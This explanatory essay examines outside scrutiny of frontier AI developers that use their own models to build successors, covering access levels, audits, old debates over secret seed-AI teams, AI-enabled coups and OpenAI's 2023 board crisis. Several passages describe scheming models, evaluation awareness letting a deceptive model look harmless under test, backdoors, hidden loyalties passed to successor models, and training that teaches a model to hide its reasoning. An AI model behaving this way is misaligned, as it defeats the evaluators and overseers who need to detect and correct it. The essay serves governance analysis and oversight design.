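# External scrutiny and governance of organisations building powerful self-improving AI systems

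## What outside scrutiny of an AI developer means

External scrutiny of an AI developer is the examination of its systems, conduct or decisions by people who do not answer to its management. Government testers, research non-profits, auditors, regulators and journalists all do this work. They focus mainly on frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Two of these companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), now use their own models to do a large part of the work of building the next ones. Much of that work happens before any product is released, so outsiders who wait for a release can examine it only afterwards.

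AI rules mostly apply when a system is released, whereas governments scrutinise other dangerous industries earlier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

### From training run to release

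Developers differ in the details, but the path from an idea to a product runs roughly like this.

1. Researchers devise possible improvements, write tests to judge them, try them out and build the winners into a large training run. A failure at any point can hold up the whole loop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on the company's use of its own AI agents. An outsider could look here at research plans and at how the company divides its computing power.
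2. In pre-training, the developer trains a large neural network to predict text and other data. It saves checkpoints along the way, which are versions of the model from particular points in its training. An outsider could test a checkpoint or ask what went into the data.
3. In post-training, the developer turns this raw predictor into a usable assistant. It trains the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then has it attempt tasks that a grader scores, and reinforces whatever scored well (reinforcement learning). An outsider could inspect the examples, the tasks, the graders and the attempts.
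4. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for misbehaviour. An outsider could repeat their tests or bring new ones.
5. Staff put the model to work inside the company, which is internal deployment. This can begin before the model is finished: Anthropic's Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", in the company's words as quoted by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* An outsider could ask what the model may do there and who or what watches it.
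6. The company releases the model, usually with a system card, a document that reports its tests and known risks. Anyone can now try the product, and the company goes on changing it.

Outside testing has concentrated on the finished model shortly before release. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, objected to this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* because misuse by insiders and misaligned AI agents can do harm while a model is still private. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing at intervals instead: when a model outperforms the previous best during training, when the developer adds tools or other features after release, and when other people's research lets users get new abilities from the model.

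Late testing also delays the release by each day an evaluator spends on the final model, whereas an examination that runs alongside training need not delay it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this case at length. Apollo, which tests models for deception, intends to sell or supply such assessments itself, but the argument about delay holds regardless.

### Degrees of self-improvement

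Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The degree of automation can vary. When AI is an assistant, a researcher decides what to do and closely directs the model as it carries out parts of the task, sometimes large ones. When AI leads supervised work, the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person oversees it. Under full autonomy, the model would find the problem, decide how to solve it, and build, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. Epoch AI, a research institute, has created a scale for this, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop).

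Both laboratories place themselves somewhere in the middle. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 at AL4, where Claude "leads", and none at AL5. The AL4 share in February was less than 1%. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

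These figures are self-assessments, and they are less reliable than they look. Anthropic derived its percentage from Slack messages and other internal records. It also reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their value. OpenAI's figures also show that heavy use of agents does not mean the agents work independently. Its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

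Experts disagree about how much any of this matters. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some experts saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* nonetheless treats highly automated research as a possible source of major strategic surprise and recommends preparing for it before the disagreement is resolved.

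### Why self-improvement makes scrutiny harder

When an AI product is on the market, users complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. A model that only staff use gets none of this scrutiny, as Kwon and Casper observe, and outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. The internal model may also be riskier than the public version. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them edit experimental code or start training runs. Internal models also don't need stable version numbers, so an assessor may have no fixed version to assess.

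*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early full treatment of internal deployment, describes the worst case, in which a company unknowingly hands its research pipeline to a scheming model, one that pursues its own aims and hides them from its developer. A more ordinary worry is that whoever directs the internal models sets the pace and direction of everything released later. This is one reason for the concern about concentrated power.

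Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, and companies can have legitimate reasons for it. If a company disclosed what share of its computing power goes to internal models, outsiders could infer how fast it is automating its research, but so could its rivals, who might then speed up. Charnock and colleagues propose giving summaries to the public and the detail to regulators and trusted third parties. They concede that this cannot protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what the detail shows, though letting regulators act on such information is part of the purpose of disclosure.

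This arrangement cannot protect every secret. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an algorithmic trick. The developer can protect training data by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting what leaves them. An algorithmic trick is harder to protect because "once the evaluator knows it, no network control can un-know it", which leaves the developer with little beyond a non-disclosure agreement. The methods that make models better at research are often this easy to pass on, so developers will have a defensible reason to keep outsiders away from them.

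Time also limits outside scrutiny. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. Anthropic says the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, so even an evaluation of 20 business days would take up nearly a quarter of one doubling period.

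Faster work also produces more to inspect. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company's after-the-fact monitoring flags some of the activity, and from this about 100,000 transcripts a week go to further automated review and about 50 cases reach a human. No outside team could read all that output either, but one could usefully examine what the monitoring filters look for, how often they miss it, and who chooses the 50 cases.

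### Five questions for any arrangement

"Independent review" can describe work ranging from a week of prompting a model to months of examining a company's files. Reviews can be compared by asking who does the review, what they may see, who pays them, who controls publication, and who can act on the findings.

Outside assessors need skill as well as independence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. That is true, and it is also why outside assessors need good access. To protect independence, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between a developer and its auditor.

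An evaluator's financial independence from a developer is a matter of degree. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). An evaluator in that position has no fee to lose, but a company that disliked its report could be slower to grant access next time.

A redaction right lets a developer remove information from an evaluator's report before it is published. Editorial control is the power to decide what the report concludes and whether it is published at all. A company may hold the redaction right and leave editorial control with the evaluator, but outsiders often cannot tell, because developers usually grant access through private contracts. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluators'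 work. In the post *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a months-long review of loss-of-control risk at AI companies complains that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to make public.

OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, but it means people within OpenAI. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell them, and perhaps the public, but the finding alone doesn't prevent OpenAI from going ahead.

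### Four kinds of access

What an outsider may see deserves a closer look, because each kind of access leaves a question that only deeper access can answer.

Outsiders can use public documents to check a developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Such criticism can show that an argument is weak, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

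Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts to a model and study its responses. This can expose a dangerous ability before release, especially if the developer switches off the safety filters and lets the evaluator read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. But no one can try every prompt, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless under test and behave differently in use. More prompts of the same sort would not rule this out.

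An evaluator with white-box access can read a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and can retrain the model to draw out hidden behaviour. With checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, the evaluator can also see how its behaviour changed. A tendency to game the training process might appear midway and be invisible by the end, because later training removed it or taught the model to conceal it. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to catch during training, and no one has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice, but Apollo argues that a plausible chance that it is easier is reason enough to look.

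Outside reviewers can learn from staff and company records why the training went as it did. For example, if a developer notices ugly reasoning in a model's chain of thought, it might train the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but Apollo argues that repeating it often enough becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thinking, and only a log of the developer's decisions would reveal the repetition.

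Company records can also show whether a change in work on one model reflects a change across the firm. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. By OpenAI's own figures, increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that decline. Someone who looked only at Astra could have wrongly concluded that research had slowed sharply across the company.

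### Transparency, evaluation, audit and shared decisions

A company can grant one of these and withhold the rest, and public discussion tends to run them together.

Transparency means that the company publishes information of its own choosing. OpenAI's September post discloses a lot, including charts of agent use and an appendix on method, but no outside body confirms any of it. OpenAI itself calls transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards necessary but not sufficient.

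Evaluation means measuring something, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks or the quality of a company's monitoring. The result may stay private, and it doesn't have to relate to anything the company has claimed.

In an audit, an independent body checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and gives an opinion. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers and would presumably do some of the auditing, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for it somewhat and to give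 more weight to their account of its present limits. They also concede that an audit is worth little without a meaningful standard to audit against.

Shared decision-making gives people outside the company a vote or a veto over what it trains, uses or releases. None of the other three implies this, since a company can carry on even after an auditor delivers a damning opinion. OpenAI writes that artificial general intelligence "must be democratically governed", and Anthropic writes that people outside AI companies should take part in deliberation over self-improvement, but neither statement gives outsiders a vote. Anthropic also says that a credible pause in development would require specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it leaves all three open.

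## The dispute over small teams that control powerful AI

Long before any company had a frontier model, people who expected self-improving AI argued about who should build it and who should be able to stop the builders. Some wanted a small expert team to get the design right before a careless team could finish building it. Others thought no team should trust itself with that much power. Much of the current dispute about AI companies repeats these arguments.

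### The plan for a seed AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that began in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a person and surpasses human intelligence through recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow, at first wanted to build it openly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that open-source programmers would contribute ideas as well as labour. By April 2001 he had added a note withdrawing this argument, and now thought that a private research team might manage with fewer resources.

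In a mailing-list message of July 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that coding an AI would take "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". He gave this, rather than secrecy, as his reason for limiting who could work on it. He said part-time volunteers could take on only parts with clean boundaries, and even those parts would belong to a closed-source project.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected outside regulation. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the people most likely to make an AI safe. He thought a review board of eminent scientists would help only if some leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would impose its ideas on all the better projects. He also didn't think anyone could write an enforceable rule. A law might require programmers to write modular code, for example,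 but a programmer who didn't understand the concept would produce code that only looked modular. He expected safety to be no easier than modularity to verify in court.

One worry is that such a team would hold enormous power. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would hold it instead. He expected a successful system to decide for itself how much of the future to shape, perhaps by acting as an operating system for the solar system. He thought the urge to abuse power was a product of human evolution that an artificial mind need not share. The programmers were therefore not supposed to choose the outcome, but they would still judge whether their design was good enough to switch on, and nobody outside the team had a say in that.

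### Hibbard and Goertzel object

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the institute had left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that researchers' good intentions would hardly matter, because the corporations and governments that built the largest AIs would set the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, and that it would need a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as regulators do for cars and household chemicals.

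Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that Hibbard had mistaken the danger. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that were fair to the whole species, so there was nothing to fight over, and that a company that tried to build in its own greed would lose control of the result. He also rejected six beliefs that he thought Hibbard's proposals depended on, including that AI would improve gradually, with no single system racing ahead, and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

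Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one regulation that would improve the odds, in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard answered that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to have all the answers on how to regulate. But Hibbard wrote a draft when the institute asked for one.

Events have not settled the argument for either man. Hibbard predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars and belong to wealthy organisations, which fairly describes the frontier developers. Yudkowsky was right that no official can tell from a system's design whether it is safe, but neither can its builders, which weakens his claim that their competence entitles them to be left alone. He also found it hard to believe that anyone capable of making an AI moral would use the skill for selfish ends, but this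 relies on the character of people whom no one has checked.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found the institute's next theory clearer but argued that it still discounted politics. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he set out an alternative based on the ordinary idea of an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others. Elected officials are agents of the voters, and chief executives are agents of the owners. Agents may serve themselves instead, so the people they represent need to see what they decide. Hibbard argued that those who design superhuman AI, or control the resources for it, are agents of all humanity, although neither law nor public opinion treats them that way. He wanted them to publish their designs to discourage corruption and let many people search for errors.

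He took most seriously the objection that malicious or incompetent people would use the published designs. He answered that better-intentioned builders would have to outcompete them, and that democratic governments had the resources to win such a race. This looks like the weakest part of his case, since private companies now train the leading models. He is more persuasive in arguing that nuclear secrecy is a poor precedent. Elites that hold nuclear secrets have a reason for restraint because they would lose productive capacity and legitimacy by using the weapons, whereas an elite that used advanced AI selfishly would gain power.

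Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and the institute's former director of research, disputed a different premise, the claim that building advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety would probably kill everyone. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he doubted that such a proof was feasible. He argued that human values are too fuzzy to turn into a precise mathematical goal, and that a proof about a physical computer depends on laws of physics that scientists may later revise. Goertzel preferred to build limited early systems and study their ethics by experiment, after which humanity could collectively decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

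Goertzel's view of safety has consequences for the size of teams, though he was not writing about that. A few brilliant people could in principle write a proof in private, whereas people come to trust an experiment when others can see its results and repeat it. He left open how humanity would make its collective decision. He also conceded that nasty people might take the early systems and use them for bad ends.

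### What openness helps and what it harms

Hibbard treated openness about decisions and openness about source code together. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. For the longer term, he found that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives. Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months of safety work before it can use its system. It can do the work and still finish first. But if publishing its methods has cut its lead to a month, a rival that skips the safety work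 may finish before it.

The same sharing would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits, which Bostrom counted in its favour. He ended up supporting partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A company could allow this without giving competitors its code, so the danger of a race does not justify excluding outsiders altogether.

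The two kinds of openness are hard to separate, though, because a supervisor may be unable to judge a plan without learning the algorithmic tricks that rivals would most like to have. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) hoped that public opinion would turn overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. Bostrom's analysis suggests that such a movement would do better to demand access to a project's goals and safety work than to its source code.

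### How a few people could take power

Hibbard warned in 2008 that AI might let a small group take dictatorial control over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could happen. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to run the ministries and a large workforce to keep the economy going. These people can stop a coup if enough of them refuse to cooperate, but AI that can replace them removes the need for their consent.

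The most direct danger is a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obey only him, and a company's chief executive could similarly replace researchers and security staff. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to state in a model's specification, which sets out how it should behave, that it must not assist a coup, and want several independent groups to then try to make the model break that rule. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power.

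Other people can read a specification and object to it, but they may never find out about a hidden loyalty. Someone with control over training could make a model that behaves as advertised in ordinary use while covertly advancing that person's interests. If the model later helps build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to systems that person never touched. The defences are security measures that apply to senior executives as well as junior staff, and audits of the model, its training data and its training code, for which black-box access would be of little use.

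A group could also gain power without tampering with anything. If it had sole use of a model far better than any other at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design, it might overpower existing institutions. Self-improvement raises this risk because a modest lead in AI research could grow quickly. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to share the capabilities with several independent parties. This last proposal is the hardest to carry out safely. An AI that is excellent at cyberattacks is dangerous in one company's hands, and giving it to fifty companies would not make it much safer. The recipients would have to be few and able to check one another.

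Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* explains how an AI company could gain a large advantage without outsiders noticing. A conventional company that wanted to multiply its research effort would have to hire people, which outsiders could see. A company with automated researchers could run more copies of them and release nothing, while governments went on watching its products. Apollo proposes that developers extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules for which staff and AI systems may use a model and for what, create a board to oversee internal deployment, and give selected information to government. The board's power would depend on who can remove its members and whether staff would follow it. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days.

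Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the full argument requires machines that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale. It also requires developers to be able to make an AI reliably loyal to a chosen person. In 2003, Yudkowsky thought no selfish builder would manage something close to this. If he was right, a would-be dictator who tries will cause an accident. Otherwise, it matters more who gives the orders as developers get better at controlling their models. An outside reviewer doesn't know whether he was right, and so has to ask about the people as well as the model.

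### The case for fewer developers

More developers would not necessarily make the world safer. When ten companies are within a month of one another, each knows that a long delay for testing would make it lose its place, whereas a single company with a comfortable lead has time to wait. Security is also easier with fewer companies, because every extra developer brings more staff and servers from which a spy could steal a model. The thief then becomes another developer, with no safety commitments. Oversight is easier too, because a small inspectorate could get to know three companies well, but not thirty.

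Another argument is statistical, and Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. His colleagues' caution couldn't prevent this because one person was enough to disclose the discovery. The person who acts in such a case also tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the item's value.

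Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would be a mistake, that N developers could each release it, and that each has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that one developer refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing the system (p = 0.05, N = 10), the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. With three developers it falls to about 14%, and with one it is 5%. If competition also makes each developer more reckless, raising p to 0.10, the chance with ten developers is about 65%.

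This is a serious argument for having few developers, but it holds only if p stays the same when the number of developers falls. A lone developer with no rivals or outside critics might become careless, and if its chance of error rose to 40%, having one developer would be no safer than having ten. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If all ten developers relied on the same mistaken safety test, they would tend to make errors at the same time, and the chance of at least one release would be closer to 5% than to 40%.

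The formula also applies to a single developer over time. A team that faces ten separate dangerous decisions, with a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake. A company that builds one model after another will face many such decisions, so each company's judgement still needs to improve even if there are fewer companies.

N is the number of people who can act alone, so people who may only inspect, criticise or object do not add to it. A world with three developers and a hundred outside reviewers still has N = 3, unless the reviewers learn enough to build the system themselves or leak that knowledge to someone who can. It is therefore consistent to accept the argument for fewer developers and still want extensive external scrutiny.

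Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone should give weight to the fact that others in the same position have chosen not to, and should share information with them or defer to a common procedure where possible. A small team that planned to build a world-changing AI before anyone could object would be a clear case of the unilateral action they warn against, even if its members were careful.

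### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A team might reply that it doesn't rely on one person's judgement, because several people check every important decision. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. As an illustration, suppose five reviewers each give the wrong answer 20% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or all five of them err:

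10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If the five reviewers err independently, their majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for any one reviewer. If their errors are fully correlated, the error rate stays at 20%, and adding four reviewers to the first increases confidence but not accuracy. If they judge identically in half of cases and independently in the rest, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time.

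Reviewers who learned to assess AI in the same laboratory may use the same test and miss the same flaw. Those who depend on one funder, or on one company's goodwill for access, share a reason to soften their findings, and friends of the team have probably already heard its explanation from someone they trust. A report signed by five such reviewers may contain little more than one judgement. The company can also cause shared errors by choosing which documents reviewers see. Five reviewers who have never met will make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading file, so access to the underlying records matters as much as their independence.

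In other respects the calculation is a poor model of real review. A security specialist and an expert on deceptive models are not voting on the same yes-or-no question, and one reviewer with a good argument can rightly persuade the other four. Reviewers also need to be competent. Five independent reviewers who each err 45% of the time produce a wrong majority about 41% of the time, about twice the error rate of the five insiders who always agree. Yudkowsky's complaint about committees of eminent but ill-informed scientists therefore still has some merit.

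In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) renewed this kind of criticism of the old plan for a small team, arguing that no one should trust such a team's checks on its own work when it is aiming for speed and secrecy. He compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a method was secure, only for someone to find years later that a proof rested on a false assumption, even though the whole field had reason to look for flaws. AI safety is less well understood, and a secret team would have no such critics. Hibbard made much the same point in 2008 when he wrote that open publication is the best way to find errors in proofs.

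One participant in the discussion of Dai's post replied that cryptographers can make systems that are probably quite secure, and that the overconfidence of many amateurs doesn't prove that an expert can't know when a system is safe. He thought that if a team really had a solution that stood up to comprehensive scrutiny, it might be right to go ahead despite serious concerns about governance and concentrated power. But it is hard to see how a team could know that its work had stood up to comprehensive scrutiny if it had kept the work secret. Another participant, partly playing devil's advocate, expected that a more democratic and bureaucratic project, such as a "CERN for AI", would turn out no better, and probably much worse. He argued that it would also neglect safety problems that are hard to explain, and that its key staff could still end up in a position to seize power.

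Wider participation therefore isn't enough by itself, because its effect also depends on what the additional people can do. Suppose again, as an illustration, that a team misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and that an independent outsider who can veto the project also misses it 20% of the time. Both miss the flaw only 4% of the time, so adding one outsider with a veto works slightly better than a majority vote of five independent reviewers. However, vetoes also delay or stop safe projects. If the team and the outsider each wrongly reject a safe project 20% of the time, together they block 36% of safe projects, and ten independent people with vetoes would block about 89%. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and it gives even a well-meaning company a reason to resist handing out vetoes freely.

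## OpenAI's board and the limits of its power

OpenAI's founders gave legal control of the whole company to a board with no duty to investors. In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer stakes to investors and staff.

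The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. Most of them could not hold a stake in the business. OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became by far the largest investor but had no seat on the board. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

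This structure was meant to protect safety when it conflicted with profit. A board with no financial stake could refuse a profitable release, or even close the company, and investors, whose returns were capped, would have less reason to fight it. Hibbard wanted the law to treat the builders of superhuman AI as agents of all humanity, and OpenAI's founding documents came close to doing so. But the directors chose their own successors, and the public had no way to dismiss them.

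### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, and by autumn nobody had replaced them. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

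On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. OpenAI announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

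On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything in the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors began talking to him.

The talks failed on Sunday. That night the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

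On Monday the staff published a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the evening. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations and had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of a nonprofit director's duty, but it was unlikely to persuade employees to stay.

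Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman gave up his board seat for the time being and agreed to an investigation into the events. Microsoft received a seat as a non-voting observer.

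### What the review found and what the directors said

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the evidence or a full account of the findings. The lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the board had acted too hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

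Toner, one of the former directors, gave more detail in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the directors had told almost nobody before they fired Altman because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. Taylor responded by citing the review's conclusions.

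Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever conceded that he had accepted some second-hand claims without checking them, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

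At the 2026 trial, the jury watched recorded testimony from two former directors. Courthouse News reports that Toner described the nonprofit's mission as "deeply related" to safety. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors again criticised Altman's honesty.

The directors' complaints are compatible with the review's finding about product safety. No particular model had alarmed the board. But part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, and they cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe what he tells them. The directors say they dismissed him for this reason. The public still cannot check this account, because the people who received the lawyers' findings also decided what to publish.

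### Why legal control was not enough

Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's value lay in its staff, computing power and models, and the board needed other people's cooperation to keep any of these.

Most employees held equity. In November 2023 the company was arranging for them to sell some of it to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many of the signatories plainly admired Altman and thought the board had behaved badly, so the sale doesn't show that they were insincere. But the structure had kept the directors free of financial interest while giving employees a large one. Equity also gave the company a hold over people who left, as became clear in the 2024 dispute over exit agreements.

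Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and held a licence to the technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared. His job offer therefore left the directors with a choice between giving in and governing an almost empty company. Nobody found out whether 700 people would have moved, which would have meant giving up valuable OpenAI equity, but the directors could hardly risk testing it.

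The board's silence made both problems worse. The four directors would not tell employees what Altman had done, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a board that gave them no explanation. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, promised an independent investigation into how it had reached its decision. The directors may have had legal reasons for caution, and some of their evidence came from executives who could have suffered for providing it. However, they had not prepared a public case for the dismissal.

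### Was the board rightly reversed?

Many people at OpenAI thought the board had made a mistake and that everyone else had corrected it. Considerable evidence supports this view. The directors did not hear Altman's side, had no successor the staff would accept, and relied on claims that one director later admitted he had not verified. More than nine in ten employees wanted Altman back, and they had worked with him far more closely than the outside directors had. Four people had made a drastic and disputed decision by themselves, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg warn against.

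The order of events counts against this view. Altman was back in November, but the lawyers did not report until March, so the people who forced his return had not seen the evidence. They may have been right about him, but they could not have known whether the board's allegations were true. Several also stood to lose a lot of money if he stayed away.

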